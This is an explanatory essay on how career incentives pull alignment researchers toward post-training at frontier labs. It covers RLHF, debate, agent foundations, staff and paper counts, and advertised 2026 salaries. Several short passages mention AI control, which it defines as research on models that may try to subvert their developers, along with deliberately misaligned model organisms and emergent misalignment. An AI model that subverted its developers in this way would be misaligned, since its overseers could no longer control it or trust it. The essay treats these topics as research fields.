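# Career incentives in AI alignment: post-training jobs and slower research agendas

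## Post-training, slower research agendas and the choice between them

AI alignment is research on making AI systems act as their builders and users intend. Many alignment researchers work at frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable general AI models, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Others work at universities and non-profit organisations, or alone on a grant. Some shape a model that customers will use within months, while others work on mathematical questions about goals and agency whose answers may take years or never come. Career incentives are the features of a job that attract people, apart from the worth of the work itself. They are the pay, the computing power available, how soon results arrive, whether the researcher may publish them, and how easily a newcomer can get in.

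### How post-training works

Developers first train a language model to predict text, feeding it enormous quantities of writing and adjusting it until it guesses well what comes next. This stage is called pre-training. The resulting model contains a lot of information but answers questions badly. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a large Llama model from Meta that had only been pre-trained. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it named George W. Bush, then continued with text about plant breeders' rights and the calendar for 2009. Post-training is everything developers do to a model after pre-training to make it follow instructions and behave as they want. Given the same words, a post-trained model of the same size gave Bush's name and the dates of his two terms, then stopped.

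*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) set out the recipe that became standard. OpenAI built InstructGPT from its earlier model GPT-3 and hired about 40 contractors to help. The contractors first wrote example answers to about 13,000 prompts, and the model learned to imitate those answers.

Next came preference data. The model produced several answers to the same prompt, the contractors ranked them, and the researchers trained a second model, the reward model, to predict the rankings. A reward model reads an answer and returns a single number. To get numbers out of comparisons, developers usually rely on a formula that Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, had taken from statistics and likened to the Elo ratings of chess players. If r(A) is the score of answer A, then

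P(a person prefers A to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)).

Equal scores mean an even chance of being chosen, and a lead of one point means a chance of about 73%. Training adjusts the scores until these predicted chances fit the choices people made.

In the last training stage, the model answers fresh prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the model towards answers that score higher. The preference data, the reward model and this last stage together make up reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Its weak point is the reward model, which only approximates what people want. When Ouyang and colleagues asked InstructGPT what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, its output was that nobody could accurately predict the outcome. They suspected the cause was their own instruction to contractors to reward humility.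 Developers limit this kind of drift with a penalty, training the model to maximise its average reward minus β times its distance from the starting model. A larger β keeps the model closer to the starting model.

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers typically alternate between post-training and testing until the model meets their specification. Some tests before release measure usefulness. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) describes others that look for dangerous abilities, such as designing weapons, or for a tendency to pursue goals the user never intended. Companies keep revising their preference data, safety policies and reward models, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes, so a post-training team never quite finishes. Current recipes also add a newer kind of reinforcement learning,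 in which a program checks the answer to a mathematical or coding problem without using human preferences.

Post-training work produces a model that passes its tests and goes out to users, and signs of progress come quickly along the way. Lambert reports that the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit research institute, raised one small model's average on popular benchmarks from 35 to 48 by redoing the post-training and leaving most of the pre-training unchanged. The reinforcement learning stage of a later model from the same institute took four weeks on 200 graphics processors. Frontier labs publish much less about their schedules, and their runs are surely larger, but a run seems to take weeks and a release months.

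### From alignment research to the standard recipe for chatbots

RLHF began as alignment research. Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind started from tasks such as cleaning a table or scrambling an egg, where people recognise success when they see it but cannot easily express it as a formula. A robot that maximises a crude formula may do something nobody wanted, and the researchers tied this to a wider worry that the objectives of AI systems might not match human values. In their experiments, a person watched pairs of one- to two-second video clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game and picked the better clip. About an hour of this feedback was enough to train novel behaviours such as a backflip, for which the researchers saw no clear way to write a reward by hand.

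Language models came next. Lambert traces the work from a first attempt in 2019, through summaries of articles and then of whole books, to InstructGPT, a project of OpenAI's Alignment team. Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT's answers to those of a GPT-3 of equal size 85% of the time. They even preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, to the GPT-3 with 175 billion. The two training runs behind the largest InstructGPT used under 2% of the computing that had gone into pre-training GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, at least for their customers' tasks, investing more in aligning existing models would be more cost-effective than training larger ones.

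OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and said it had used the same methods, with slight differences in how it collected the data. By Lambert's account, many companies still doubted in 2023 that they needed RLHF, and some form of preference training became a minimum requirement for a good model late that year.

People disagree about how much of ChatGPT's success RLHF explains. In the comments under *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, a post on the forum LessWrong, one participant credited RLHF with most of it, arguing that little else separated ChatGPT from GPT-3. Others pointed to the free and convenient chat window and thought that imitating good example dialogues would have worked about as well. The closest thing to a test in that thread is a comparison of two OpenAI models, an earlier one trained to imitate highly rated answers and a later one trained with reinforcement learning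 against a reward model. One participant who had seen side-by-side comparisons called the gain real but modest, though OpenAI may have changed other things between the two. The same participant argued in the post that the team behind ChatGPT would have arrived at RLHF, or something equally good, without any push from alignment researchers. RLHF went from alignment experiment to mass product in about five years, and researchers still disagree about whether improving it counts as alignment work.

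### Scalable oversight

RLHF depends on people who can tell a good answer from a bad one. Delaney and colleagues point out that as models improve, evaluators will face answers they do not fully understand, and gathering enough judgements may become too slow and expensive. Scalable oversight is the search for ways to supervise AI systems on tasks that people cannot judge unaided.

Debate is the best-known proposal. Delaney and colleagues credit it to Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, who put it forward in 2018; Christiano and Amodei had also worked on the 2017 experiments with video clips. Suppose a judge has to decide whether a very long computer program is safe to install. One AI argues that it is safe. A second AI argues that it is not, pointing to a particular line and explaining how an attacker could exploit it, and the first has to answer on that line. The judge could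 never have read the whole program but may be able to settle this one point, and training then rewards the AI that wins. Debate assumes that, in the limit, it is easier to argue compellingly for a true claim than for a false one, as Arb Research states in its third annual review of technical AI safety. If false claims are just as easy to defend, the debate does not help the judge.

Research on scalable oversight has an experimental part and a theoretical part, and they make for very different jobs. Experimenters have no superhuman system to supervise, so they build a stand-in, for instance by having a weak model grade a much stronger one on questions whose answers the researchers already know. They then measure, for example, how far a method outperforms plain RLHF and at what gap in ability it stops working. Such a study usually takes months, about as long as other machine learning experiments.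 It needs strong models and the computing power to run them, and frontier labs have both. A lab may also be able to use the result in its own post-training.

Theorists want to know what would have to be true for a method to work at all. Arb Research describes the aim as a proof that a safety process will, in the limit, meet some specification, provided it has enough good human data, training time and network capacity. For debate, that means stating the conditions under which the honest side wins and proving that it does. Theorists use game theory, learning theory and complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are to compute. They need little computing power, but they have no score to measure progress by, and a theorem whose assumptions fit no real model may never be of use. How long a usable result takes is hard to say, but in 2024, six years after debate was proposed, Delaney and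 colleagues still judged it too early in its development to help with deployed systems.

Because of this split, the same incentive can have opposite effects on people who describe their subject in the same words. Abundant computing power gives an experimenter on oversight a reason to work in a lab and continue the same research, while for a theorist it is mainly a reason to change subject.

### Agent foundations

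Agent foundations is further from current models than either part of scalable oversight. It is mathematical and conceptual research on what goals, agency and rational choice are, and its researchers hope that alignment methods can eventually be based on it. "Slower agendas" is shorthand for agent foundations, scalable oversight theory and other work whose results take years and may never come.

One question in this area is whether an AI system that can modify itself will keep the goals it started with. To keep its goal, such a system should replace part of its code with a better version only when the new version would still pursue that goal. Testing the new version does not settle this, because it will meet situations the tests did not cover and may handle them in ways the old version could not foresee. The old version needs a general argument about a reasoner more capable than itself. The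 new version will face the same problem when it designs its own successor, so a small error could grow with each step. Researchers cannot prove anything here without an exact definition of what it means for two systems to have the same goal when their inner workings may have little in common.

A finished result in agent foundations might be such a definition, a theorem that builds on one, or a proof that the goal cannot be reached. Arb Research includes impossibility results among the aims, along with the conditions that any aligned system would have to meet. In its account, the last step is to design architectures that stay safe when a system reflects on itself, which the theory would "eventually" make possible. Theoretical work of this general kind was in print by 2015, two years before the experiments with video clips, and its practical benefits are still to come. Researchers do get partial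 results along the way, but they have no test on an existing model that would show whether a line of thought is making progress.

### The claim under test, and three different moves

Delaney and colleagues expected AI companies to concentrate on methods like RLHF and neglect more speculative ones like debate, because the "pay-offs will be quicker and more likely". They based this forecast on reputation, regulation and the usefulness of products, and deliberately left out the values of leaders and staff. A forecast about companies doesn't show that individual researchers respond in the same way. The claim under test is that career incentives draw alignment researchers into post-training at frontier labs and away from slower agendas, more than their own views about what matters would. The main alternative explanation is that researchers go where they think the work matters most.

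Conviction and career incentives are hard to tell apart as explanations, partly because the same feature of a job can support both. In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues defended working on current models because it gave them a clear empirical feedback loop, which they considered essential for refining alignment techniques. They conceded that this approach did not directly address the problems that arise only with superhuman systems. There is no reason to doubt their conviction, but quick feedback also gives a researcher something to show at the end of the year, so the incentive explanation would predict the same preference.

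Talk of researchers "going into post-training" also lumps together three moves that have different causes. One is the move from a university or non-profit to a lab. This changes the researcher's employer but not necessarily their subject, since someone who joins a lab safety team may go on working on debate. People also leave labs. By the time the InstructGPT paper appeared, Christiano had gone from OpenAI to the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that works on alignment theory.

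A researcher at a lab may transfer from its safety team to a product-facing post-training team, which works on models meant for release and which the company judges by how those models perform. Safety researchers can also end up doing product work without changing teams. OpenAI's Alignment team built InstructGPT as alignment research, and its members ended up improving a system that customers were using.

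Newcomers choosing a first job have no earlier agenda to abandon, and their options depend heavily on who is hiring and who has time to train them. If most newcomers start in post-training, slower agendas shrink as a share of the field even if nobody leaves them.

An incentive may strongly affect one of these moves and barely affect another. For example, a pay gap between non-profits and labs could help explain why people join labs, but not why they transfer within one. The later sections therefore consider which moves each incentive affects.

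## How many people, papers and jobs each kind of work has

If career incentives draw researchers out of slower agendas, those agendas should be small, especially compared with post-training. Four sources have relevant figures. Arb Research's 2025 review estimated how many people work on particular research agendas. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) listed the organisations that do technical safety research and estimated the staff of each. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) sorted papers from ten conferences by topic, and Delaney and colleagues sorted safety papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

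The table below shows McAleese's staff estimates, the conference papers and the company papers. Staff numbers are in full-time equivalents (FTEs), where one FTE is one person working full time. The table also includes interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, for comparison.

| Kind of work | Staff in 2025 (FTEs) | Conference papers, 2020–2025 | Papers from three labs, January 2022–July 2024 |
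| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Post-training and RLHF | mostly left out | 398 | 31, debate included |
| Scalable oversight | no separate figure | 113 | part of the 31 |
| Agent foundations | 8 | 37 | 2 at most |
| Interpretability | 122 | 761 | 19 |
| All safety work counted | 604 | 2,182 | 80 |

The columns are only roughly comparable because the researchers drew the boundaries between topics differently. The choice of boundaries matters most for post-training, where it changes the total by hundreds of people.

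### People

Arb Research estimates that more than 500 FTEs work "in some sense" on what it calls "iterative alignment", which means nudging pre-trained models by optimising their output. They are the post-training teams at most labs, and most of the industry funds them. In the *Methodology* page of its review, Arb Research calls the agenda "enormous, leaderless and unselfconscious". Presumably many of the 500 work on making a model's answers clearer or its code better, and would not call themselves alignment researchers. The estimate is rough, because Arb Research spent about two hours on each entry and relied on public information, and it gave no upper limit.

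McAleese started instead with organisations. For each one he looked at the team page, LinkedIn profiles and published work, then made what he calls "an intuitive guess" at the number of FTEs. He estimated that active technical safety organisations had 604 FTEs in 2025, about twice the 300 or so he had estimated in 2022. Adding up his table by category gives 190 FTEs at organisations with a mixed programme, 122 at interpretability groups, 100 at groups that test models, for instance for dangerous abilities, and 82 at groups working on the safety of language models. Each organisation gets a single category, so all 40 of Anthropic's FTEs count as interpretability, although Anthropic does other safety research too.

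McAleese gives Google DeepMind 30 FTEs and OpenAI 15, so the three labs have 85 between them. Arb Research's estimate of 500 post-training staff is much larger, partly because the definitions differ. McAleese told a reader that he counted teams working full-time on technical safety or interpretability. That excludes product-facing post-training teams, even those that use methods alignment researchers invented. Including post-training staff, roughly 1,100 people work on alignment, and nearly half of them do post-training. Without post-training staff, the total is about 600, and the three labs employ one in seven. Agent foundations makes up about 1% on either definition.

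Because the two counts use different definitions, a researcher who moved from OpenAI's safety team to a product-facing post-training team would drop out of McAleese's total but stay in Arb Research's. Neither count tracks individuals, so neither shows how many of the 500 once worked on a slower agenda. Many of the 500 are probably engineers who would have taken another software job if post-training did not exist. The ratio of about 60 post-training staff to one person in agent foundations is therefore a poor guide to how many researchers have switched because of incentives.

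Outside the three labs, McAleese counts 519 FTEs at universities, non-profits, start-ups and government bodies, and only 8 of them are in agent foundations. The largest employer in his table is the British government's AI Security Institute, with 50 FTEs, ahead of Anthropic. METR and Apollo Research, two organisations that test models, have 31 and 19. Most of these employers don't sell a chatbot, so the pull of product work at frontier labs can't be the whole reason so few people work on agent foundations. Funders and researchers outside the labs also seem to favour experiments on existing models, whether because results come sooner or because they think the experiments matter more.

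#### How far the headcounts may be too low

Several readers of McAleese's post thought his numbers were too small. One was surprised by the figures for Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and another put Google DeepMind's safety team at more than 40 people. McAleese replied that he had estimated these teams from their research agendas and publications, and that he could have underestimated them because both companies had been growing quickly. He also noted that a lab may have many employees who work on safety some of the time, and that he had no way to add up their hours.

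Another reader noticed that McAleese's figures for past years were higher in his 2025 post than in his 2022 post. If he kept discovering people who had been working on safety all along, the reader reasoned, the current total might also be too low by 50 to 100%, which would put the actual total between 900 and 1,200. McAleese said the figures rose partly because he had added organisations, which supports the reader's suspicion. He had also changed how he estimated earlier years. In 2022 he assumed that each organisation started with one person and grew steadily to its present size, but in 2025 he assumed that each had been its present size since its founding. This change inflates the figures for past years but isn't evidence that the 2025 total is too low.

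Undercounting probably affects agent foundations more than most topics. McAleese's 8 FTEs consist of 5 at Dovetail Research, 2 at CORAL and 1 at Orthogonal. He left out the 10 he assigns to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he marks as closed for technical research since 2024. Nearly all his rows are organisations or university groups. Only two are individuals working under their own names, and he classes neither under agent foundations, although people can do theoretical alignment research alone on a grant. Arb Research names five people working on natural abstractions, a theory of how different minds come to share concepts. It names three more working on what it calls the learning-theoretic agenda, a mathematical theory of intelligent agents. Some of these eight people may already be in McAleese's total. Even if the true figure for agent foundations were three times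 his, it would be 24 FTEs, or about 4% of the field as he defines it.

#### Scalable oversight

Headcounts for scalable oversight are harder to estimate because the topic is spread across several categories. McAleese puts it in his mixed category, together with research on attacks that get models to ignore their rules. Arb Research divides it into several agendas and can count the same person under more than one, so its estimates cannot be added up. One of these agendas is weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a weaker model supervises a stronger one. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2025) gives an estimate of 2 to 20 FTEs, a tenfold range that suggests how little outsiders know about the size of these groups.

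That agenda is also the experimental side of the subject. For debate, Arb Research names three researchers and the AI Security Institute, and it also lists two of the three at Google DeepMind. The Alignment Research Center, with 4 FTEs, is the only organisation McAleese describes as doing theoretical AI safety research. The theory of scalable oversight therefore seems to have about as few researchers as agent foundations, though some of its researchers work inside a frontier lab or a government institute.

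### Conference papers

Papers are better documented than staff. Silva and Oduro produced figures for each safety topic while studying whether safety research deals with harm to Black people. They collected 69,290 papers accepted to the main programmes of ten conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics between 2020 and 2025. A language model read each paper's title and abstract and picked out those likely to be about safety or ethics. A second version of the model then reread those, dropped any that treated the subject as a side note and gave each remaining paper one main topic.

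The result was 2,182 safety papers. There were 34 in 2020 (0.5% of all accepted papers) and 1,282 in 2025 (6.4%). Over the same period, the share of safety papers on agent foundations fell from 17.6% to 0.6%, and Silva and Oduro write that the topic "almost disappeared".

Agent foundations' share of papers fell from 17.6% in 2020 to 0.6% in 2025, but its number of conference papers stayed about the same. The topic had 6 of 34 papers in 2020 and 8 of 1,282 in 2025. Silva and Oduro count 37 papers on agent foundations across all six years, which leaves 23 for the four years in between, or just under six a year. To keep its 2020 share, the topic would have needed about 226 papers in 2025.

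The conferences also grew, from 6,946 accepted papers in 2020 to 20,160 in 2025. Agent foundations' share of those papers fell by about half, from 0.09% to 0.04%. The number of agent foundations papers stayed about the same, while the total almost tripled and the number of safety papers grew 38-fold.

If a large share of agent foundations researchers had left for post-training, agent foundations papers would have become rarer, unless newcomers replaced those researchers at the same rate. The flat count fits better with a field that grew through newcomers, nearly all of whom chose other subjects. The timing also fits this explanation, since safety papers went from 160 in 2023 to 580 in 2024 and then more than doubled. Silva and Oduro connect the change to the release of chatbots, which came with more research on alignment training, safeguards and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a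 model misbehave). A newcomer in 2024 could run experiments on a chatbot that had not existed when the agent foundations researchers chose their subject.

#### How much weight the paper counts can bear

There were only 34 safety papers in 2020, so moving one into or out of agent foundations changes that category's share by about three percentage points. Silva and Oduro mark the shares as unstable for years with fewer than 50 papers. The fall from 17.6% looks large mainly because it starts from a year with so few papers.

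The classification also adds some uncertainty. Silva and Oduro had a model from a different developer repeat the exercise on a sample of ethics and safety papers, and its labels for a paper's broad topic matched the original ones 85% of the time. They give no separate rate for safety papers. Agreement of about 85% would be good enough for the large topics, but a handful of mistakes would matter among 8 papers. The definition of safety is also narrow, covering research on highly capable systems but not general reliability. Of 1,882 papers that another study of many of the same conferences had classed as safety research, Silva and Oduro's screening put only 27% in that class. A paper on the mathematics of rational choice could easily have been classed as general machine learning.

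Conference programmes also miss a good deal of research. Silva and Oduro left out workshops, journals, preprints and company reports, and their count misses theorists who publish only on forums. Conference counts can be misleading, as they are for AI control, which is research on ways to get useful work from a model even if the model is trying to subvert its developers. Silva and Oduro found only 2 conference papers on control in six years. Yet Arb Research lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, the AI Security Institute and Redwood Research, a non-profit, as working on it in 2025, and some of these are among the best-resourced organisations in the field. Control researchers experiment on existing models and can get quick feedback, so the low count is not because the work is theoretical.

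McAleese's table lists no such backers for agent foundations, so the field's low paper count probably does reflect a small number of researchers. But control shows that paper counts can't be treated as headcounts.

The 398 papers on alignment training outnumber those on agent foundations by more than ten to one and those on scalable oversight by about three and a half to one. These ratios also need care as a guide to post-training jobs, because a university group can write a paper on preference training without anyone joining a lab. The count reflects what researchers find worth studying and what conferences accept, and it includes work by people whom no frontier lab has ever paid.

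### Company papers, and a forecast

Delaney and colleagues' 2024 sample of research done inside frontier labs is still useful as history. They went through the websites of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI and searched a preprint server for papers whose first author listed one of these companies as an employer. They kept 80 papers from January 2022 to July 2024 on making advanced AI safe, and assigned each to the best-fitting category.

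Human feedback had the most papers, with 31. Interpretability had 19, robustness (keeping a system's behaviour acceptable on unusual inputs) had 10, and tests for dangerous properties had 9. These four categories contained 69 of the 80 papers. The "safety by design" category, which covered agent foundations and two other long-term approaches, had 2.

Some of the 31 papers on human feedback are not about post-training, because Delaney and colleagues put debate and other forms of scalable oversight in the same category as RLHF. The labs also did not publish everything they worked on. Delaney and colleagues point out that a company that discovers how to make a model both safer and more useful has a commercial reason to keep the method from its competitors. Post-training produces many such discoveries, while a proof about the limits of debate would help a competitor much less, so the published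 record probably understates how much post-training work the labs did.

To correct for unpublished work, Delaney and colleagues applied their three tests of reputation, regulation and usefulness to each category. RLHF scores well on all three, with the largest gain in usefulness. It also protects a company's reputation by making its chatbot less likely to insult customers, and it reduces output that the law may forbid, such as hate speech or advice on committing crimes.

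Debate offers none of this yet, and agent foundations has even worse prospects. The public pays little attention to long-term theoretical research, and a regulator can hardly require a company to make a conceptual breakthrough. Even if the research succeeds, the resulting systems might at first be less capable than existing ones. Delaney and colleagues concluded that such research may conflict with companies' shorter-term priorities, and they did not expect the companies to take it up.

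The interpretability papers don't fit this account well. They made up nearly a quarter of the sample, although customers hardly notice such research and it benefits products only indirectly. Delaney and colleagues suggested that good interpretability research impresses the technical specialists whom companies want to hire. But most of the papers came from Anthropic, and Delaney and colleagues also allowed that the company's values and history might be the explanation. If so, the convictions of a company and its staff can sustain a research programme that commercial incentives alone would not have favoured. Few other parts of these figures allow conviction to be distinguished from incentives, though the evidence here comes from a single company.

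#### What happened after 2024

Delaney and colleagues thought companies would do more research on control if outsiders showed that it was promising. They expected little growth in research on model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave so that they can study the result, because it might alarm the public or create legal trouble for a company that had documented the faults of its own technology. They added that Anthropic might continue anyway.

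A proper test of the forecast would repeat the classification for papers published since July 2024. Arb Research's review allows a rougher test, since it names people and organisations active on each agenda up to November 2025. The forecast looks right for control. Delaney and colleagues had found no control papers from the three companies, but Arb Research's review lists all three as working on it by 2025.

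The forecast for model organisms looks less accurate. In 2025 there was a burst of research on a new topic, emergent misalignment, where training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it misbehave in many other ways. Every experiment therefore involves creating a misbehaving model on purpose. Arb Research names Miles Wang, whom it lists at OpenAI, among the researchers on the topic, so at least one company other than Anthropic was willing to work on deliberately misaligned models despite the supposed risk to its reputation. The experiments also give quick results, which may have outweighed the concern about bad publicity.

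Research on debate and other kinds of scalable oversight weakened at OpenAI but continued at Anthropic and Google DeepMind. By the time Delaney and colleagues published, OpenAI had disbanded its Superalignment team, which it had set up to work out how to control systems far more capable than people. A year later, Arb Research found no named successor to the team. Jan Leike, who had co-led it, announced that he would continue this line of research at Anthropic. Google DeepMind still had people working on debate.

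The forecast that agent foundations would stay neglected seems to have held, since none of the groups McAleese lists under that heading belongs to a frontier lab. But the forecast would be right whether companies neglected the topic because of commercial pressure or because their researchers sincerely believed it led nowhere. Of these forecasts, the one about model organisms best distinguishes the two explanations, because the research there went against the incentives.

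### New posts and reassigned staff

Someone looking for a first job cares more about how many people a field is hiring than how many it employs. McAleese's table gives a rough idea of hiring because it includes the year each organisation started. Of the 604 FTEs in 2025, 470 are at organisations founded in 2021 or later, including Anthropic. Six of those 470 are in agent foundations.

McAleese fitted a curve to his data and found that technical safety staff had grown by 21% a year, close to the 20% a year that Arb Research gives for the field. At that rate the field added about 105 posts, net of departures, in the latest year. Agent foundations, as McAleese defines it, has shrunk, although a share of the new posts equal to its share of existing staff would have given it one or two. A 2020 version of his table using organisations' present-day sizes would have shown agent foundations with 12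 of 154 FTEs, or 8%, most of them at MIRI. Many organisations were smaller in 2020, so the real total was probably lower and the real share higher.

A newcomer who wants to work on agent foundations may therefore wait a long time for a vacancy, and may move into experimental work or post-training before one appears. Unlike a researcher who gives up theory for a higher salary, this newcomer never gets the chance to choose theory. Small differences in funding also matter in a field this small. One grant for three people would raise the number of agent foundations researchers in McAleese's table by more than a third, but would barely change the number of post-training staff.

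There is no comparable growth rate for post-training teams. One reader of McAleese's post compared his curve with another set of figures and suggested that capabilities research, which aims to make models more able, was growing by 30 to 40% a year. Post-training staff often do both capabilities and safety work. If their numbers grew by 35% a year and those of technical safety staff by 21%, the ratio of post-training to technical safety staff would double in a little over six years, even if no one changed jobs.

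Companies can also change how many people do each kind of work by moving staff. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that it had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, nearly four times the 40 FTEs that McAleese had estimated for its safety research a year earlier. None of these areas is alignment research, so the move did not add anyone to work such as the theory of debate.

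The reassignment also shows that a headcount can change for reasons that have little to do with career incentives. The engineers kept the same employer, but the company's priorities changed. Any future count that includes security under safety will show a jump at Anthropic in 2026, but the jump will not be evidence that researchers have become keener on safety or that pay for safety work has improved.

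## Pay, equity and job security

Many people assume that high pay at frontier labs draws alignment researchers into post-training. If so, post-training teams should pay more than alignment teams at the same lab. Job advertisements are the best public evidence, because California requires employers to state the salary range they expect to pay, and OpenAI and Anthropic both hire in San Francisco. The rule doesn't cover company shares, so the labs' advertisements offer shares without giving an amount.

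### What the labs advertised in 2026

OpenAI advertised several post-training jobs. For *Agent Post-Training, API & Power Users*, it wanted researchers to build tests from software developers' real work, turn the model's failures into training data, and help decide which fixes were ready for the next major training run. *Research Engineer / Research Scientist- Personal AGI (Post Training)* was a job on a team that prepares models for ChatGPT, and the ideal candidate was "passionate about product-driven research". OpenAI also advertised two other jobs in agent post-training, *Researcher, Agent Post-Training* (2026) and *Researcher, Context* (2026).

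OpenAI was also hiring for alignment and safety. The *Researcher, Alignment Oversight* would develop ways of supervising AI agents, including systems that monitor what the agents do in actual use. The *Researcher, Alignment CoT Monitorability* would study whether monitors can detect misbehaviour from a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. *Researcher, Misalignment Research* (2026) was an opening in the safety department.

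Anthropic's closest job listing to the slower agendas was *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science*, whose topics included scalable oversight and whose sample projects included experiments on debate. The *Research Engineer, Production Model Post-Training* (2026) would take models through the whole of post-training and produce the versions of Claude that customers use. The *Research Engineer, Code RL (Reinforcement Learning)* (2026) would train models to write and repair software, setting the tasks and building the programs that score the results. This is also post-training, of the newer kind that relies on automatic checks.

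The table lists annual salary ranges, excluding bonuses and shares. Where the posting date isn't known, it gives the month when the advertisement was online.

| Lab | Date in 2026 | Job | Type of team | Salary range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | January | Alignment Science | Alignment | $315,000–$340,000 |
| Anthropic | 6 March | Alignment Science | Alignment | $350,000–$500,000 |
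| Anthropic | 6 March | Production Model Post-Training | Post-training | $350,000–$500,000 |
| Anthropic | 11 June | Code RL | Post-training | $500,000–$850,000 |
| OpenAI | 24 April | Agent Post-Training | Post-training | $295,000–$445,000 |
| OpenAI | 29 April | Misalignment Research | Safety | $295,000–$445,000 |
| OpenAI | 12 May | Alignment Oversight | Alignment | $250,000–$445,000 |
| OpenAI | 23 May | Context, Agent Post-Training | Post-training | $250,000–$380,000 |
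| OpenAI | 6 June | API & Power Users | Post-training | $295,000–$445,000 |
| OpenAI | August | CoT Monitorability | Alignment | $250,000–$445,000 |
| OpenAI | October | API & Power Users | Post-training | $380,000–$500,000 |
| OpenAI | October | Personal AGI | Post-training | $380,000–$500,000 |

### Do post-training teams pay more?

In the spring of 2026, post-training jobs at Anthropic and OpenAI mostly did not advertise higher pay than alignment jobs. Anthropic posted its alignment job and its production post-training job on the same day with the same pay range. In late April, OpenAI advertised jobs in agent post-training and misalignment research five days apart, with similar ranges. In May, the maximum for one of OpenAI's post-training jobs was $65,000 below the maximum for Alignment Oversight. Alignment researchers at either lab had no obvious financial reason to move to one of these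 post-training teams that spring.

OpenAI's pay ranges had diverged by the autumn. Between June and October it raised the range for the API and power users job by $85,000 at the bottom and $55,000 at the top. The midpoint was $440,000 for the October post-training jobs and $347,500 for the August alignment job, a difference of about 27%. The advertisements were two months apart, and OpenAI may have raised alignment pay in the meantime. Pay can change quickly, as when Anthropic raised the advertised maximum for its alignment job from $340,000 in January to $500,000 by early March.

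The largest pay gap is within Anthropic, where reinforcement learning jobs start at $500,000, the top of the alignment range. The midpoint is $675,000 for Code RL and $425,000 for alignment, a difference of $250,000 a year. Both jobs were open at the end of June, when *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment* (2026) still listed $350,000 to $500,000.

Some of that gap probably reflects who applies. Anthropic's *Research Engineer, Machine Learning (Reinforcement Learning)* job, which had the same $500,000 to $850,000 range in April, was aimed at people with industry experience in machine learning research. Anthropic asked alignment candidates for some experience contributing to empirical AI research. If the reinforcement learning teams hire more senior people, the pay difference for someone qualified for both jobs would be smaller than the ranges suggest. But the candidates overlap. Anthropic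 wanted strong software engineers for both jobs and counted experience with reinforcement learning in an alignment candidate's favour. A researcher who runs debate experiments by training models against each other has some of the skills the better-paid teams need.

Whether pay draws people out of alignment within a lab depends on which post-training team they could join. Advertised pay gave little reason to move to production post-training at Anthropic in March or to agent post-training at OpenAI in April. It gave a strong reason to move to reinforcement learning at Anthropic, if internal transfers get the advertised rates. The advertised ranges are for outside applicants, and a lab may not raise the pay of someone who changes teams.

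The bottom of a pay range matters more to newcomers, since a lab is likely to place them there. OpenAI's minimum was $250,000 for the August alignment job and $380,000 for the October post-training jobs. The higher minimum may only mean that OpenAI wanted more experienced people for post-training, in which case a newcomer could not have earned the extra $130,000.

#### Theorists are in a different position

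These comparisons apply to alignment researchers who run experiments. In every alignment job advertisement whose duties are known, the lab wanted people to train, test or monitor models. Anthropic held all the interviews for its alignment job in Python, and told applicants that it views AI research as "an empirical science" and values progress on its long-term goals over "smaller and more specific puzzles".

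A theorist who proves results about debate or works on agent foundations would have to change methods to get a lab salary, even on a team whose stated subject is scalable oversight. Equal pay across teams doesn't help this person much, because the financial choice is between their present salary and a lab salary for a different kind of work.

### Labs against everyone else

Universities, non-profits, government institutes and grant-makers pay very different amounts. A postdoctoral researcher at an American university typically earns well under $100,000, while some non-profits pay much more because they recruit from the same pool of engineers as the labs. The comparison assumes a salary of $150,000 a year outside the labs, which is a round number and not an average. The next table shows total salary over four years, before tax and excluding shares, if the ranges stay the same.

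| Job | Bottom of range | Middle | Top of range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Outside the labs, assumed $150,000 a year | – | $0.60 million | – |
| OpenAI, alignment (August) | $1.00 million | $1.39 million | $1.78 million |
| OpenAI, post-training (October) | $1.52 million | $1.76 million | $2.00 million |
| Anthropic, alignment or production post-training | $1.40 million | $1.70 million | $2.00 million |
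| Anthropic, Code RL | $2.00 million | $2.70 million | $3.40 million |

At OpenAI, the gap between the alignment team and an outside job is about $790,000 over four years, roughly twice the $370,000 gap between alignment and post-training. At Anthropic, a researcher who joins the alignment team from outside gains $1.1 million, and one who then moves to Code RL gains another $1.0 million.

Whether the larger pay gap is within labs or between labs and outside employers depends on the assumed outside salary. Pay on Anthropic's alignment team is closer to outside pay than to Code RL pay if the outside job pays more than $175,000. At OpenAI the threshold is $255,000. Many non-profit and public posts pay less than either figure, so the larger gap is between them and the labs.

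Comparing pay in dollars may also overstate how strongly the best-paid teams attract researchers, because an extra $100,000 matters less to someone earning $425,000 than to someone earning $150,000. Going from $150,000 to $425,000 multiplies pay by 2.8, while going from $425,000 to $675,000 multiplies it by 1.6. At both labs, the gap between outside pay and lab pay is proportionally larger than the gap between teams whenever the outside job pays less than about $270,000.

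Pay therefore explains why researchers join labs better than it explains why they choose post-training once there. The reinforcement learning teams are the main exception. Labs also attract researchers with computing power and colleagues, and some scientists accept lower pay in return for the freedom to publish.

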